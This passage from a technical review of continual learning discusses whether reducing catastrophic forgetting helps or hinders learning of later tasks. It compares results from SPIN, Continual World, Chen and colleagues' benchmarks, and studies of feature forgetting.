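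Newer methods often aim to improve both sides of the trade-off. *Inclusive Training Separation and Implicit Knowledge Interaction for Balanced Online Class-Incremental Learning* (Wen, Heinis and Choi, 2025) uses two output layers on shared features. The first learns mainly from new images and the second only from stored ones. After each update, the second layer moves 1% of the way towards the first, so new knowledge reaches it gradually. On miniImageNet in ten tasks, with 1,000 stored images, this method had the highest average accuracy of those compared and the best combination of low forgetting and low intransigence.

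Wu and colleagues kept the methods the same but changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Their optimiser, SPIN, keeps a fast and a slow copy of the weights. The fast copy takes the ordinary updates, and after each one the slow copy moves 5% of the way towards it. The slow copy serves as the final model. SPIN computes each gradient at a point 5% of the way from the fast copy to the slow one.

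SPIN was tested with 11 methods on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images and class-incremental testing. The table shows eight of these methods. SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches, COPE represents each class by a prototype that changes over time, MOSE trains several layers of the network to classify, and "paired networks" is the method of Wang and colleagues. AAA is averaged anytime accuracy, and RF is relative forgetting.

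| CIFAR-100 (%) | ACC: SGD | SPIN | AAA: SGD | SPIN | RF: SGD | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 27.94 | 33.31 | 36.86 | 46.18 | 39.14 | 36.70 |
| DER++ | 26.10 | 35.90 | 35.16 | 45.49 | 53.30 | 42.41 |
| COPE | 30.81 | 34.18 | 37.76 | 44.62 | 13.64 | 12.50 |
| SCR | 29.82 | 31.53 | 42.55 | 45.70 | 50.47 | 51.33 |
| ER-ACE | 28.54 | 36.14 | 38.38 | 45.91 | 17.24 | 19.27 |
| GSA | 33.25 | 36.79 | 44.91 | 50.43 | 36.53 | 39.45 |
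| Paired networks | 38.80 | 41.74 | 47.80 | 51.29 | 37.56 | 33.78 |
| MOSE | 44.18 | 47.18 | 56.53 | 58.55 | 33.47 | 31.35 |

SPIN raised final accuracy for all 11 methods and reduced relative forgetting for eight. The other three, ER-ACE, GSA and SCR, forgot a larger share of what they had learned, but their final accuracy still rose, most likely because they had reached a higher accuracy before forgetting. Low forgetting also doesn't reliably identify the best method. With SGD, COPE lost 14% of its best accuracy and MOSE lost 33%, but MOSE's final accuracy was 13 points higher.

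Most of SPIN's benefit may come from averaging the weights, an older idea. With GSA and 1,000 stored images, AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached 27.8%. Adding the slow copy alone raised this to 31.3%, and computing the gradients between the two copies raised it to 32.2%. The second copy takes up memory, but not enough to explain the gain, since GSA reached 48.5% with SPIN and 15,000 stored images, compared with 46.9% with SGD and 30,000.

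The gains also appeared on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, where final accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.4% for replay and from 14.2% to 17.5% for DER++. Each result comes from a single run.

The choice of optimiser can also change the ranking of methods. On CIFAR-100, DER++ ranked below ordinary replay when both used SGD, but above it when both used SPIN. Switching replay from SGD to AdamW raised its final accuracy to 33.1%, higher than five of the ten more elaborate methods achieved with SGD.

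## Does forgetting less help later learning?

A network that retains more of what it learned from earlier tasks may have more knowledge to reuse when learning a new one. But the methods that reduce forgetting also restrict training on the new task, and researchers disagree about which effect is larger.

One side argues that a network restricted to prevent forgetting should learn a new task less well than an unrestricted one, unless the knowledge it kept helps more than the restrictions hurt. Chen and colleagues attribute this position to Hadsell, Rao and colleagues' review *Embracing Change* (2020) and to the robot experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues.

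Chen and colleagues argue that if the tasks have something in common and the network has enough capacity for all of them, features that are useful for old tasks should also be useful for new ones. Forgetting destroys some of these features, so a network that forgets less should start the next task with better features. If it still learns that task less well, they attribute this to the restrictions on its training.

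Protecting a network against forgetting can improve its features and still lower its learning accuracy (LA). Suppose a protected network has better features, so it scores 55% on a new task after a few examples, while an unprotected one scores 50%. After full training, the protected network could still have lower LA, at 68% compared with 72%.

### Continual World

The main stream in Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues' robot-arm benchmark, goes through ten tasks twice. The network learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and practises each task for a million steps on each pass. At every step, it receives 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the objects, and outputs four numbers that move the arm. The network has four layers of 256 units and a separate output layer for each task.

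The table gives success rates from 0 to 1, averaged over 20 runs. Forgetting is the average drop in success over all 20 tasks, so adding it to final success gives the success rate just after learning. Negative transfer means the network learned more slowly than one trained on the task alone.

| Method | Just after learning | Forgetting | Final success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
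| A-GEM | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| VCL | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.34 |

VCL and MAS are weight penalties like EWC, but they use other methods to estimate which weights matter. With all four penalties, the networks forgot almost nothing but learned more slowly than networks with no earlier training, as expected from the argument from restrictions.

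PackNet is the exception. After each task, it prunes the network, freezes the weights that the task uses and leaves the rest for later tasks. It forgot nothing, and its transfer was about as high as that of sequential training, so preventing forgetting need not reduce transfer, even on this benchmark. But PackNet must be given the number of tasks in advance and, at test time, which task each test comes from. Its transfer was also still far below the 0.46 that Wołczyk and colleagues estimated a good method should reach.

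Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize final success. Lighter penalties might have improved transfer but increased forgetting, so the table may not show the best transfer each method could achieve.

Full replay had the worst transfer even though it kept all the data. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect the cause is specific to learning from rewards. Their learner includes a second network, the critic, which estimates future rewards. The penalty methods could leave the critic free to adapt to the current task, but replay also made it fit the old tasks.

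Repeating the same tasks didn't help much either. With sequential training, transfer fell from 0.32 on the first ten tasks to 0.08 when they were repeated. With PackNet, it fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Poor memory is one possible reason. Another is that the learner emptied its store of recent experience and began with random movements at each change of task. When Wołczyk and colleagues removed this reset in a separate test, transfer from a task to itself improved.

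Wołczyk and colleagues still give faster learning of new tasks as a reason to improve memory. In another experiment, they trained networks on three tasks in a row, choosing a first task that helped with the third and a second task that helped less or did harm. Training on the second task reduced the first task's benefit to the third, even with methods that protect old tasks. A learner that had kept everything useful from the first task should have done at least as well on the third as if it had skipped the second. Chen and colleagues start from a similar premise.

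### Chen and colleagues' six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested whether networks that forget less have features better suited to the next task. To measure this, they froze the features between tasks and fitted a temporary classifier to a few labelled examples of the next task, as described earlier. Most of their experiments used a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18.

They compared sequential training, A-GEM and replay with two methods that could use all the data from earlier tasks. One was multitask training, which adds the loss on earlier tasks to the loss on the current one. The other was FOMAML, a meta-learning method that takes trial steps on some batches from a task, computes the gradient on another batch from the same task, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights that let learning from one batch help with the next.

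For each benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between retention and few-example transfer. It is 1 if the networks that retain more always have the better transfer score, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The ranges below cover classifiers fitted to 5, 10 and 20 examples per class:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Random initial weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
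| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 5 tasks of 20 classes | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| CLEAR10 | 10 years, same 10 classes | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| CLEAR100 | 10 years, same 100 classes | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Split ImageNet | 100 tasks of 10 classes | 0.79 to 0.85 | – |

Every correlation is positive, and the two longest streams have the highest correlations when the initial weights are random. The weakest correlations are on the superclass benchmark, where each task contains one class from each of 20 broad categories. With five examples per class, the correlations there could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11 with random initial weights and 0.40 with pretraining). When Chen and colleagues used the few examples to train the whole network instead of only a classifier, the correlations on this benchmark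 were weaker still, at 0.16 to 0.38, while those on Split ImageNet stayed above 0.8.

CLEAR contains photographs of the same kinds of object from successive years. With random initial weights, every method's accuracy on earlier years rose after it had learned them, by 1 to 9 points on average, so the CLEAR results hardly concern forgetting. The correlation therefore means that networks whose accuracy on past years improved most also tended to have better features for the following year.

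### Split ImageNet

Chen and colleagues' longest stream splits all 1,000 ImageNet classes into 100 tasks of ten, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Each task has about 9,800 training images, and the network made 100 passes over them. Forgetting here is the average drop in accuracy since each task was learned, averaged again over the whole stream:

| Split ImageNet | Forgetting (points) | LA (%) | ACC (%) | Feature diversity |
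|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 54.6 | 72.2 | 13.4 | 272.0 |
| A-GEM | 50.5 | 71.7 | 16.8 | 274.1 |
| Replay | 27.6 | 69.7 | 43.4 | 289.2 |
| Multitask training | 16.8 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 274.9 |
| FOMAML | 10.6 | 71.9 | 59.7 | 305.6 |

Sequential training ended with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. FOMAML reduced forgetting by 44 points and had nearly the same learning accuracy. So there was little sign of a trade-off between forgetting less and learning new tasks, even by the measure that Chen and colleagues consider unfair to protected networks.

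Replay lowered LA by 2.5 points, perhaps partly because of its settings. For multitask training, Chen and colleagues chose the weight on old data that gave the best LA on separate validation images, but for replay they fixed it at 1. A lower weight might have reduced the drop in LA, perhaps with more forgetting.

These were offline experiments. Chen and colleagues increased the number of passes until learning accuracy stopped improving, so a method that only slowed learning had time to catch up. With a single pass, training may end before such a method catches up, as in the earlier two-weight example.

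### Does retention cause the transfer?

The two methods that forgot least on Split ImageNet, multitask training and FOMAML, could also train on the most data. By task 50, they had access to every image from the 49 earlier tasks, while sequential training had only the current task's images. Replay kept ten images per class, or about 1% of the training data by the end. Training on many classes together could both improve the features and reduce forgetting, even if neither caused the other.

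The number of independent comparisons is also small. Chen and colleagues treated each run of each method as a separate point, but five runs of the same method are not five independent tests of whether less forgetful methods transfer better. If the comparison used only the rankings of five methods, a rank correlation of at least 0.9 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That is still some evidence, but much less than the reported p-values suggest.

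Comparisons that vary one method's settings are more informative. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the replay memory on the two CIFAR-100 benchmarks, forgetting usually fell and few-example transfer rose. But a larger memory also supplies more varied images to train on.

EWC gives a cleaner comparison because it uses no old images. On Split CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reduced forgetting from 32.1 to 22.0 points and raised few-example accuracy (ten examples per class) from 71.6% to 74.3%. Penalizing all weights equally gave intermediate results on both measures. The 2.7-point gain in few-example accuracy is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in each score, about two points either way, and the stream had only five tasks.

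Another method that uses no old data starts from a pretrained network. It first fits the new task's output layer with the features frozen, then trains the whole network. On Split CIFAR-100, this reduced forgetting from 24.3 to 4.5 points compared with ordinary sequential training, while LA rose slightly, from 89.6% to 90.3%. The method also had better few-example transfer than FOMAML, although FOMAML's forgetting was no higher.

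Chen and colleagues point out that this method also kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet. They count ImageNet as part of what a network can forget, which is a reasonable extension of their argument. However, the method's learning rate was a tenth of the others', which probably helped preserve the pretrained features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the output layer first.

The proposed mechanism has weaker support than the correlation. Chen and colleagues suggest that less forgetful features are more diverse, meaning they spread different classes apart and keep each class compact. On Split ImageNet, FOMAML had the most diverse features. Multitask training forgot much less than replay, but its features were hardly more diverse than those of sequential training. On Split CIFAR-100, where retention and transfer were most closely related, the diversity scores of all five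 methods lay between 224 and 226, so diversity can't explain much of the difference in transfer.

### Forgetting inside the features

The argument from features holds only if forgetting damages them. Ordinary forgetting scores don't test this, because accuracy also falls when the features change and no longer match an old output layer. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by fitting a new linear classifier to the current features with the old task's training data.

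In offline sequential training on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but the new classifier reached 64.8%. With replay of 20 images per class, final accuracy on the first task was 61.3%, and the new classifier reached 76.0%. Replay therefore raised accuracy by 40 points at the network's output, but by only 11 points when the new classifier was applied to its features. On a stream of 200 small tasks, the features from sequential training eventually became as useful for the first task as those from distillation.

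Davari and colleagues also trained on the ten tasks in a single pass. The new classifiers averaged 36.4% over all tasks after sequential training, 36.0% after distillation and 43.5% after replay. Replay improved the features in the online setting too, but distillation did not. Because these scores are for old tasks, they are only indirect evidence about learning later ones.

In one experiment with EWC, stronger protection against forgetting lowered accuracy on new tasks. A network trained on ImageNet learned three further tasks in sequence: indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Its accuracy just after learning these tasks averaged 66.9% with plain sequential training, 62.1% with a light EWC penalty and 53.2% with a penalty 16 times as strong. The strong penalty preserved ImageNet accuracy best.

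Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, dispute the idea that features forget only mildly. They divide the loss of accuracy on a task by the gain from training on it:

relative feature forgetting = (accuracy just after learning − later accuracy) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy just before)

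Suppose a classifier fitted to a network's features scores 70% on a task before the network trains on it, 85% just after and 71% later. The drop is only 14 points, but it erases 93% of the gain. When Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 miniImageNet tasks in sequence, it lost nearly all of what each task had added, except for the first few tasks.

The network could have learned almost everything it retained about those early tasks from the other tasks. For each of the first nine tasks, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same stream with that task left out. Just after the original network trained on the task, its features were 12 to 23 points better for that task than the second network's. By the end of the stream, this lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

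They then tested whether the lost features would have been useful for something new. They saved a copy of the sequentially trained network after every task, joined the features of all the copies and fitted a classifier for a twentieth task that none had trained on. This ensemble learned exactly as the single network did, but it could not lose features. After the first task, its accuracy on the unseen task grew by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the single network. (These are evidently relative increases, because the ensemble's final lead was 11.6 percentage points.)

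This is much closer to a causal test than a comparison of unrelated methods is. The ensemble has far more features, but it kept its advantage when Hess and colleagues reduced the number. Several saved copies may also be more reliable than one for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Because the copies never helped to train one another, the test shows that the lost features were useful, but not that a single network could keep them without learning less.

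Methods that try to keep the features in one network had mixed success:

| Split miniImageNet | LA with a refitted classifier (%) | Gain on unseen task over random weights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Distillation | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

Forgetting less helped only when the method had learned something that another task could use. Replay and MAS reduced feature forgetting but accumulated about as much useful knowledge as sequential training, probably because they had learned less from each task. Distillation lost little learning accuracy and clearly improved performance on the unseen task. PackNet again forgot nothing, but its features were the least useful, perhaps because it keeps separate weights for separate tasks.

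### Few-example tests in 2026

In June 2026, Inamdar and colleagues extended few-example testing to every past and future task. After each task, they gave the network up to ten labelled examples per class from the task being tested and updated it ten times before measuring accuracy.

With five examples, a sequentially trained network recovered much of the accuracy it had lost on old tasks and came close to networks that had replayed old images throughout training. Its accuracy improved more on old tasks than on tasks it had never trained on, so it had kept part of what it learned. By this test, much of the accuracy lost to forgetting in standard benchmarks is recoverable, which weakens the case for expecting large differences in transfer.

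EWC did well on future tasks in a stream of five digit pairs but fell sharply behind in streams of 20 tasks. Its accuracy on new tasks, given a few examples of each, declined after the first few tasks in the stream, even on rotated digits, where the tasks have much in common. Sequential training remained competitive, and both it and replay improved slightly as the stream went on.

The EWC result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that less forgetting under EWC went with better transfer. The number of tasks may explain the conflict, since EWC's penalties accumulate and Chen and colleagues tested it on only five tasks. But the settings also differed. Inamdar and colleagues made 50 passes over each CIFAR-100 task and took their settings from earlier papers, so a penalty better suited to 20 tasks might have done less damage.

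They also tried preparing the network directly for future tasks. Before each new task, they used meta-learning to train it on five examples per class from up to three upcoming tasks. For most methods, this improved the accuracy reached from a few examples on tasks beyond those three, except when the tasks shared little structure. A real stream would not provide examples from upcoming tasks, but the experiment suggests that training a network to adapt quickly can help even without a better method for preventing forgetting.

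### Facts and definitions in the dispute

Part of the disagreement is only about whether a measure of forward transfer should include any harm that preventing forgetting does to learning new tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues' measure includes it, but Chen and colleagues' does not. Chen and colleagues accept that reducing forgetting can reduce transfer if the measure includes this harm.

How much preventing forgetting impairs the learning of new tasks remains a factual question, and the two sides tested different methods. In Continual World, the weight penalties reduced success just after learning from 0.78 to between 0.45 and 0.62. Chen and colleagues' main comparisons include no weight penalties, and replay lost 2.5 points on Split ImageNet after 100 passes. These results don't show how much either side's methods would impair learning in the other's setting.

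The other factual question is whether a protected network is a better starting point once the restrictions are removed. Continual World didn't test this. Chen and colleagues' results mostly favour protected networks, but EWC's decline in the longer streams and PackNet's poor features are evidence against a general rule. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Inamdar and colleagues measured few-example transfer after a single pass over photographs, so the question is still unanswered for that common online setting.

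### When old knowledge helps with a new task

Forgetting can also interfere with a new task while the network is still learning it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) studies pretrained agents that at first encounter only some of a new task's situations. While they train on those, they lose skills they will need later in the same task. Adding methods that preserve the pretrained skills improved performance in every environment tested, and doubled the best previous score for a neural network on the game NetHack. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiments changed retention directly.

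Work on language models also includes cases where less forgetting did not reduce transfer. *GRID* (2025), which compresses a growing collection of learned prompts, greatly reduced the number of forgotten tasks. Forward transfer rose from −4.92 to 1.84 on one model and from −2.42 to −0.09 on a larger one, but fell on a third. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) aims to prevent forgetting and achieve positive transfer by aligning the new task's gradient with the part of the network used for the most similar earlier task.

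Better forward transfer can also come with an increase in measured forgetting. *C-Flat++* (2025) reports better forward transfer than its baselines but apparently more forgetting in four of seven comparisons. It attributes the additional forgetting to higher accuracy before the drop. Final accuracy was still higher in nearly all cases.

*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* suggests that the amount of new data matters as much as retention. In one language-model experiment, the new task had only ten labelled examples. Mixing in data from well-matched earlier tasks raised accuracy by 6.6 points, about as much as ten more labelled examples would have. Replaying earlier tasks indiscriminately gave less than half that gain, and starting from earlier weights gave no measurable gain. Across five classification tasks, the benefit shrank as the new task's own data increased, and it eventually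 became a loss. Data from some earlier tasks lowered accuracy on a new one, so a learner may also need to choose which earlier data to use.
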